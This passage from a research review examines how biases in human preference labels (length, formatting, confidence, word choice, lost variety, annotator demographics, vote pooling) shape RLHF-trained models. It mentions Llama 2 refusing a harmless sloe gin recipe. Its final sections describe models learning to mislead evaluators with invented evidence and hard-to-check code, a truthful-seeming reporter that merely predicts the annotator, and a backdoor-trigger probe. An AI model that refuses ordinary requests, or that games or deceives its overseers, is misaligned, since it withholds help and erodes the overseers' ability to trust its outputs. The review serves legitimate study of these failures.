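MultiPref's annotators favoured Markdown almost exactly as strongly as length, with log-odds of 0.98. DPO made replies a third longer but raised the share with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, less than the measurement's uncertainty. The formatting gap shows that the policy's implicit reward had nevertheless learned the preference for Markdown. The size of a bias in the labels therefore doesn't by itself predict how much training will change behaviour.

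In the LMArena votes, Zhang and colleagues found bold text, lists and exclamation marks more often in winning replies than in losing ones. GPT-4's judgements in other datasets showed the same pattern, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters didn't. These counts don't show whether the formatting itself caused the preference, because a stronger chatbot may both use more formatting and give better answers.

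Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of format by having automated judges compare replies that had a given feature with copies that lacked it. A judge unaffected by formatting would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76%. One reward model chose bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15%. After other researchers retrained it to remove several other biases, it chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%. These comparisons tested only automated judges, so the evidence about people remains correlational.

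Zhang and colleagues also tested how few biased labels it takes to bias a reward model. They started with pairs that GPT-4 had scored and deleted every example containing a list. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. Then they added pairs in which a reply with a list beat the same reply without one. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. This rose to 77.5% at 0.7% of the data and 79.5% at 1.4%. For bold text, biased pairs making up 0.7% of the data raised the rate at which the model chose bold replies from 57.5% to 88%.

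The earlier two-feature reward model suggests why so few pairs were enough. When two replies differ only in whether they use a list, the model attributes the whole preference to the list. The researchers had also removed every ordinary pair with a list, so no other label could correct the weight on lists. A normal dataset contains many such pairs, so 100 biased ones would probably matter less.

They next used four reward models, one trained on the filtered data and three with added biases, to rank five replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 59,000 prompts. They then trained the model by DPO on the best and worst reply to each prompt. All four resulting policies used bold text and lists more often than the original model, including the one trained using the filtered-data reward model, so removing formatted examples wasn't enough to stop the increase. The result may differ from MultiPref's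 because the pairs in MultiPref were fixed in advance, whereas picking the best and worst of five replies by a biased score selects for formatting.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with people. A language model rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list structure, jargon or vagueness. A vague version mentioned many related points without giving detail on any. Reward models favoured the exaggerated versions more often than people did, so they had overrated these features. In sycophancy, by contrast, a reward model can copy its annotators perfectly and still make the policy one-sided. Further training on pairs designed to break the association between these features and preferred replies reduced the overrating, but more labels of that kind wouldn't remove a preference that annotators really share.

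### Confidence

An annotator who can't easily check a claim may judge it by how confidently the reply states it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied this with summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

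In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models sound either assertive or hesitant. The researchers checked a sample of the replies themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers', leaving out refusals. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive replies and fewer in hesitant ones. They also thought hesitant replies contained more factual errors than ordinary replies, while the researchers found fewer. Hesitant replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. One weakness is that the researchers expected this effect and also provided the labels that counted as correct.

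Suppose annotators accept every correct answer and catch 60% of errors in hesitant answers but only 40% in assertive ones. If a model is right half the time, they accept 70% of its hesitant answers and 80% of its assertive ones. If it is right 90% of the time, they accept 94% and 96%. Training on these labels could therefore reward an assertive tone most on subjects where the model is least accurate.

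Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and quality. They note that the direction of causation is unclear, because people may also judge good answers to be more assertive.

The evidence that training makes models more assertive is weaker. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without RL. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The researchers call this result preliminary because the models also differed in size, base model and data. Llama 2 wasn't always confident, though. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal or harmful and gave no recipe.

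*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a more controlled test. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with RL and asked it to state its confidence in its answers. Ordinary training left both its confidence and its accuracy where they had been. The researchers then subtracted a charge for length from the reward:

r − λ × (tokens/100)

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and reply length would have thought the correction worked.

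A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, which a length penalty discourages. In this experiment, correcting another bias caused the overconfidence, not RLHF on its own. The same work surveys 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and finds none that measured the trained policy's confidence. Neither this experiment nor that of Hosking and colleagues changed the human labels, so the idea that annotators' trust in assertive text makes models overconfident is plausible but untested.

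### Overused words

Chat models use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people do. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for a connection with human feedback by first identifying words that training on such feedback might have made more common in Meta's Llama. They then imitated the labelling process by asking participants to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. Participants tended to prefer the versions that contained them.

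This shows that people comparing texts can favour these words, but not that the annotators who trained Llama did, because the participants were different people and Meta's original labels aren't public. Annotators with other backgrounds, instructions or pay might have chosen differently. The SFT demonstrations could also have contained the words already, in which case preference labels may have added little.

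If annotators did favour such words, even a weak preference could make a model use them much more often. If they chose the version with "delve" 52% of the time, the score gap would be 0.08, which would multiply the odds of the word by 2.2 at κ = 10. To make a rare word ten times as common at the same κ, annotators would need to choose the version containing it about 56% of the time. Ordinary quality checks can easily miss a preference that small.

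Researchers can measure overuse more easily with the names of fictional characters. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. They computed the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where cᵢ is how often name i occurs and N is the total number of named characters. If a model names ten characters and calls four of them Elara, with six other names used once each, the result is 12/90, or 13%. Without any correction the average was 7.3%. Turning on a model's reasoning mode made no difference.

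Forbidding the most common names made other names common instead, and it cut the share of names found in civil registers by more than half. Another method had the model propose several sets of names with probabilities, then avoided those it had used often. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%.

Many models from different companies share this habit, but the experiment didn't test whether annotators like the names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute one pattern to the lighthouse stories in OLMo 3's training data, which is a stronger claim than Hamilton and Mimno's counts support.

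### Loss of variety

Repeated names are one example of a wider loss of variety. After fine-tuning, a model asked the same question many times tends to give more similar replies than its base model would. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, proposes that annotators contribute to this by favouring typical text. As Skobelev, Fithian and Han summarise the finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tended to choose replies with a higher probability under a base model, even when both replies were equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore attributes the loss partly to the data, and not only to the training algorithm.

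The effect on the policy follows from the formula for the best RLHF policy. If annotators judge a reply by its quality r plus a bonus for typicality, their reward is

r(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x)

where α is the strength of the bonus. Putting this in place of r gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + ακ) × e^(κ r(x, y))

Replies of equal quality keep the proportions they had in the base policy if there is no bonus (α = 0). With a bonus, training raises the base policy's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common replies more common and rare ones rarer.

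Suppose a model sets half its stories in a lighthouse, 30% in a bakery and 20% in a submarine, and all three kinds are equally good.

| Typicality bonus at κ = 10 | Lighthouse | Bakery | Submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| α = 0.1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| α = 0.5 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

When α is 0.1, annotators comparing a lighthouse story with a bakery story choose the lighthouse story only 51% of the time, but that preference is enough to raise the lighthouse story's share to two thirds.

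Typicality can't be the only cause, because models also lose variety before they see any preference labels. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the same base model. They drew 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Variety left after SFT | After DPO | After RL |
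|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (no SFT) | (no DPO) | 93% |

Olmo 3's Think version lost most of its variety during SFT, when it learned to imitate 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on data from more sources, which restored some variety before DPO reduced it again. RL-Zero, trained with RL directly from the base model, kept nearly all of its variety. The three versions differ in both data and method, but they show that SFT on data from a narrow source can reduce variety more than preference training does. Few of Olmo 3's preference labels came from people, so the losses during DPO are weak evidence about human taste.

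Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the number of effectively different stories per prompt dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6, although vocabulary became more varied. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, because it compared individual stories and not whole sets.

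Other models lose variety at different stages. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models target proportions, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured how far their repeated answers departed from those targets. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, the error rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama 3.1 to 0.34 in the fine-tuned version. It rose from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF. OLMo-2's error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RL.

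Models behave similarly when choosing answers in set proportions, a narrower skill than writing varied stories. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts.

Training on human examples can also restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people it imitates, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. Three of four fine-tuned models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on questions from large social surveys. After SFT on enough real survey answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and SFT reduced their variety towards the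 human level.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching rates is at most

√KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the human distribution of answers and q is the model's. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the rates can differ by no more than 0.1. Imitating people accurately therefore rules out a severe loss of variety. The proof doesn't help with preference training, which aims at a high reward instead of an accurate copy.

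Fine-tuned models also keep information about the options they rarely choose. When Jang and colleagues asked a model to write out the whole distribution in one reply, its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it drew one answer at a time. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this information by asking a model for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, then picking one according to those probabilities. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used can't by itself solve the problem, but they tested only switching off the model's reasoning, not asking for several replies at once.

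None of these experiments retrained a model on human labels with the preference for typical text removed. A developer could do this by pairing replies that have similar probability under the base model, training on those pairs, and comparing the result with ordinary training on the same prompts.

### How strong the evidence is

| Bias | Do annotators favour it? | Do trained models show more of it? | Does changing the labels change the behaviour? |
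|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Strong evidence, though longer replies may also contain more | Strong, with both PPO and DPO | Moderate: balancing labels changed two of three reward models, and discounting length in DPO halved the lengthening |
| Formatting | Moderate: human votes correlate with bold text and lists | Mixed: a clear rise in one DPO experiment, almost none in another | Moderate for reward models, using artificial labels; weak for policies |
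| Confidence | Moderate: crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive text | Weak: confidence rose in a controlled test only with a length penalty | Not tested |
| Overused words | Moderate, from people standing in for the original annotators | Strong that models overuse words; weak that preference labels are the cause | Not tested |
| Loss of variety | Moderate: annotators favour typical replies of equal correctness | Strong, but much of the loss can occur in SFT | Not tested for preference labels; SFT on human answers restores variety |

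## How the choice of annotators changes the model

Many annotators prefer long or formatted replies, but their answers to other questions, such as whether a joke is racist or a reply is considerate, vary with their beliefs and background. A developer who hires different annotators may get different labels for the same replies, and therefore a different model.

### Who finds a post offensive

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 social media posts, five of which were prejudiced against Black people. The participants then answered questions about their own attitudes.

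For the five prejudiced posts, ratings depended more on participants' beliefs than on their race. Ratings of racism had a correlation of −0.57 with scores on a scale of racist beliefs, −0.44 with being conservative, and +0.53 with believing that hate speech does harm. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants at 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism didn't differ significantly. A developer who balances annotators by race alone could still get a pool whose beliefs lean one way.

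Because the first study used only fifteen posts, Sap and colleagues ran a second with 571 posts and 173 annotators, six of whom rated each post. The link with racist beliefs remained. More conservative annotators were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, gave anti-Black posts scores that were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs. A developer who filters training text with such a detector applies those annotators' standard to text that no annotator has read.

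For chat replies, the widest survey of opinion is PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated 68,371 replies in 8,011 conversations. The participants included samples meant to match the British and American populations. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities on a slider from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little disagreement. The importance of a model reflecting their values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

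PRISM can't fully separate differences in judgement from differences in what people asked. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people usually scored different replies, and some groups raised certain topics more often than others. The sample spans 75 countries, but all the participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues note that they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

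### Training on one group's labels

To find out whether such differences affect the model, researchers have to show different groups the same replies and train on each group's labels separately. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,095 participants, of whom 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote replies to prompts about gender, and was sometimes told how to answer, for example as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all.

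Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. These figures compare odds, and the differences in the share of people are smaller. For example, if half of women would call a reply toxic, about 45% of men would, and if half of white participants would call it emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

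Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies.

| Labels compared | Behaviour measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness, 0 or 1 | +0.049 |
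| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness, 0 or 1 | +0.046 |

All three differences are averages over the seven models, and they are statistically significant but modest. Replacing men's labels with women's had about a seventh of the effect of training on everyone's toxicity ratings, which lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. The differences didn't extend to the other measure. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

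Conservative and Black participants had given the replies higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their labels scored lower on it when GPT-4o-mini rated them. These participants may have counted some replies as emotionally aware that GPT-4o-mini wouldn't. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies, but that doesn't make its standard neutral. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users, but Ali and colleagues didn't ask each group to judge the finished models. So although the experiment is good evidence that the choice of annotators changes a model's behaviour, it gives little evidence about whose labels are better.

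People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for the groups' toxicity ratings. Knowing that an annotator is a woman or a conservative therefore does little to help a developer predict how that person will judge a particular reply.

### Rating scales and disagreement

The way Ali and colleagues processed the ratings affected the models more than the choice of annotator group did. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways.

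| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply, rounded | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One participant's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity 53% more than majority voting, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the gap may come from the amount of data, because each reply had about three ratings and keeping them all gives about three times as many labels as a vote. The unanimity rule discards most of the data, since participants rated about 85% of replies differently from one another.

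Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both leave one label per reply, and averaging still did 45% better. But three people rating on a five-point scale often give three different answers, and Ali and colleagues broke these ties at random. This may be why majority voting did barely better than taking one person's rating. A larger panel or a simpler question would produce fewer ties.

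Reducing the five-point scale to three points cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.225, and reducing it to two (agree or disagree) cut the improvement to 0.198. The two-point version left out neutral answers, so it also had fewer examples. All participants had answered on the five-point scale, and they might have answered differently if offered only two options.

### Dialects and countries

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Ryan, Held and Yang found that alignment training improved models' abilities in several languages. But it also created disparities in how the models handled different English dialects and opinions from different countries.

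Annotators' judgements may not be the main cause of such disparities. The prompts and candidate replies also come from particular places, and nearly all of Ouyang and colleagues' prompts were in English. Ali and colleagues had Americans rate replies and Germans rate translations of them. After controlling for age, gender, politics and ethnicity, they found no significant difference between the two groups on any of their five measures. The study covered only two wealthy Western countries and one topic, so differences elsewhere could be larger.

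### When a minority cares more

Developers usually pool everyone's labels and train one reward model, which doesn't receive information about who gave each label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For the other users, that information could decide whether they can afford to go.

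Suppose 60% of users prefer reply A, which leaves out the grants, by 1 unit of benefit. The other 40% prefer reply B, which explains them, by 5 units. Across all users, B is better on average by

0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units

If each user always chooses the reply they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Optimisation can then enlarge that advantage, as it did in the Great Wall example. The minority's strong preference counts no more than a weak one would.

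More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. If the minority preferred B by only 1 unit, A would be better on average by 0.2, but the votes would still split 60–40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

The result changes if people choose less reliably when they care less. Suppose each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, with one unit of benefit equal to one unit of log-odds. The majority choose A only 73% of the time, while the minority choose B more than 99% of the time, so B wins 56% of comparisons overall and gets the higher score. People's mistakes can therefore give the reward model some information about how much they care, but a developer can't count on the mistakes following this pattern.

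It isn't obvious that strong preferences should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The minority in the grant example have a good reason to care, but another small group could feel just as strongly that a chatbot should repeat the group's propaganda.

### Why pooled rewards follow the Borda count

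With more than two replies, a pooled reward doesn't simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks each reply y by

average over the other replies y′ of P(y chosen over y′)

This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that annotators compare every pair of replies equally often, and that the reward model can give any reply any score.

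The gradient of the loss explains the result. Training raises a reply's score if the reply wins more often than the scores predict and lowers it if the reply wins less often. The scores therefore stop changing when each reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the replies end up ranked by their actual win rates.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

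| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats every other option head-to-head, but B has the highest average and gets the highest reward, 0.31 more than A. At κ = 10, a policy that started with equal probabilities would produce B about 21 times as often as A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

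Some people would call B the fairer choice, because everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. The influence of C is harder to defend. A would have won if the developer had collected only comparisons between A and B, so adding C changes the winner even though nobody prefers C to B. The developer's choice of candidate replies can settle a disagreement between annotators.

Annotators can also gain by giving false answers. If the 60% who want A claim to prefer C to B, the average win rates become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A gets the highest reward. Annotators rarely see enough of the process to plan this, but an organised group voting on a public website might.

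Each annotator in the example is consistent, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce their pooled choices. In those choices, A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C. Scores that fit both results would predict that A nearly always beats C, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues similarly warn that methods based on pairwise comparisons may have trouble learning from people with diverse viewpoints.

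Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the pooled reward still ranks replies by average benefit if annotators' departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Careless clicking fits this assumption reasonably well, but a dispute between two groups over the same reply does not. The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous number of related replies, and the model itself changes as developers collect more data.

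### Recording more than a single score

Ratings are one way to capture how much people care. A reward model trained to predict ratings learns their average, so in the grant example it would favour B by 1.4 units. This works only if a unit means the same to everyone. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores on PRISM's scale are harder to compare between people than rankings are. People can also exaggerate their ratings to shift the average.

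Another approach is to learn a distribution of rewards for each reply. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues give every reply a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss when annotators choose reply a over reply b is

−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A large s suggests that the reply's value depends on something the reward model can't see. With only two replies, many combinations of means and spreads fit the votes equally well, so the method has to learn the spread from comparisons with other replies.

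They tested this on HH-RLHF, without marking for the reward model which labels concerned helpfulness and which harmlessness. They measured how often the reward model scored a reply that complied with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) above a safe reply.

| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
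| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its worst 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row takes each reply's score from near the bottom of its distribution, which penalises replies that are good by one standard and bad by the other. This nearly halved the jailbreak figure compared with the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label, but lowered accuracy by 2 points. The hidden context was the labelling task, not the annotator's identity, so the test doesn't show that the method would protect a minority of users.

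If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can also model the annotators. Ferrara and colleagues replace the single bias term θ in their DPO loss with a separate θₖ for each annotator k. If two annotators have judged enough of the same pairs, comparing their votes shows how much more one of them favours long replies, for example. Learning every θₖ separately is slow. With 60 annotators, the average θₖ moves 60 times more slowly than a single shared θ would, so Ferrara and colleagues learn one shared average and each person's deviation from it.

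In one experiment, 60 simulated annotators favoured replies signed with names associated with a particular gender or race. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) moved the model from an even split to using the favoured kind of name 96% of the time. A correction tested in the same experiment removed 81 to 95% of the shift.

The correction produces one policy for everyone, with the annotators' differences removed. That works when the differences come from a prejudice about names, but not when they come from a disagreement about religion or politics, where the developer may want to serve both sides. Ferrara and colleagues cite a method by Chidambaram and colleagues that trains a separate model for each type of annotator. In the grant example, one model would explain the grants and the other wouldn't, and the developer would have to decide which model each student gets.

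None of these methods can recover a preference that annotators couldn't express because no candidate reply reflected it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues addressed this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that gives annotators more varied replies to choose from. According to Ali and colleagues, Zhang's team compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied much less among the models than among the people. Even with more varied replies, a developer who pools the annotators' votes will still get a Borda-style compromise.

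### Personal models

A developer could go further and fit a model to each user. PRISM allows some research on this because it links every rating to a profile of the rater. But it has only about 46 rated replies per person, far fewer than developers normally use to train a reward model, so a personal model would also have to use ratings from similar people or rely on what users write about themselves. PRISM also includes participants' descriptions of how a model should behave, which could serve as a personal set of principles. However, how important participants said each quality was beforehand was only weakly related to how they later rated it in conversations.

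The main objection to personal models is that they could entrench what their users already think. *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists the reinforcement of bias among the risks. Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and chooses the agreeing reply over a correction 90% of the time. A policy that starts at 50% agreement and trains on this user's labels at κ = 1 will agree 90% of the time. If it trained instead on labels from a panel that chose the correction 80% of the time, it would agree 20% of the time.

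One reply is that developers could use each user's labels to set the tone and length of an answer, but apply a shared standard to factual questions, such as whether the wall is visible. This fits Coyne's advice to split annotation into separate questions, and PRISM's participants largely agreed that factual accuracy matters. The approach is less helpful on questions such as abortion, where people disagree about values as well as facts.

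Defenders of personalisation can also point out that a single model spreads the views of whoever labelled its data to everyone who uses it. That is a reason to distrust a narrow panel of annotators, but a model that repeats each user's opinions can still do harm. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) suggests that a model could instead present several reasonable answers. A user who asked about abortion would see the main positions, including ones they reject. Annotators who prefer to hear their own view might mark such a reply down, so a developer would have to reward the range of answers directly instead of relying on each user's ratings.

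## What models learn beyond the labelled examples

Even when annotators agree and every label is correct, the labels may not determine what a model learns. Suppose annotators compare pairs of replies to users who have said something false, and always choose the reply that corrects the user. A model could fit those labels by learning to correct false statements, to contradict users, or to give whatever answer an annotator would believe. These rules lead to the same choices in training but to different replies when a user is right or an annotator is wrong. This is called underdetermination, which means that many rules fit the same examples and the labels don't identify the one the developer intended.

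### Telling the truth and predicting the annotator

The rules "give the true answer" and "give the answer the annotator will mark as good" are especially hard to tell apart, because they produce the same answers until the annotator makes a mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system picks plans whose videos look good to them. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would then look fine, even though the predictor must have represented the tampering internally to predict the footage correctly.

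A developer could add a second output, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can give reliable labels only in simple cases, so the developer has to train on those and hope the reporter also answers truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that would fit the labels equally well. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal information into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. If a plan removes the diamond and fakes the footage, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

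Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. Suppose an annotator answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong because of common misconceptions, such as the one about the Great Wall. A model that always gives 99% probability to the annotator's answer has an average loss of 0.01. One that gives 99% to the true answer has an average loss of

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 4.61 = 0.10

The truthful model's loss is ten times as high, and lowering its confidence to 98% barely helps.

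This argument shows that the wrong rule can fit the labels, but not that training will produce it. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. They think a reporter trained on easy questions could plausibly answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already represents what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure.

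One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, whereas a translator's answer also depends on facts the camera doesn't record. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, then answer as if it were real. Its answers would then vary enough to earn the reward without being honest.

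### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder for people to notice. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average).

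Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on demonstrations and then trained them further with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

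Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
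| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing.

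The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the untrained models' and contained more believable invented evidence. One evaluator mentioned an argument's made-up figures as a reason to agree with it. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, which the programs often passed. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to read and evaluators found its mistake.

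The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't simply trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This supports the idea that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

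The programming result is weaker evidence about human labels because the researchers wrote that reward, and a program that passes two easy tests meets its criterion exactly. The Chatbot Arena version is closer to ordinary practice. Both models are small and old by current standards, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors.

Examining a model's internal activity may not expose the problem either. Wen and colleagues used a probe to look for bad programs written by their own model, and it did little better than guessing. The same probe had identified bad programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them after a trigger.

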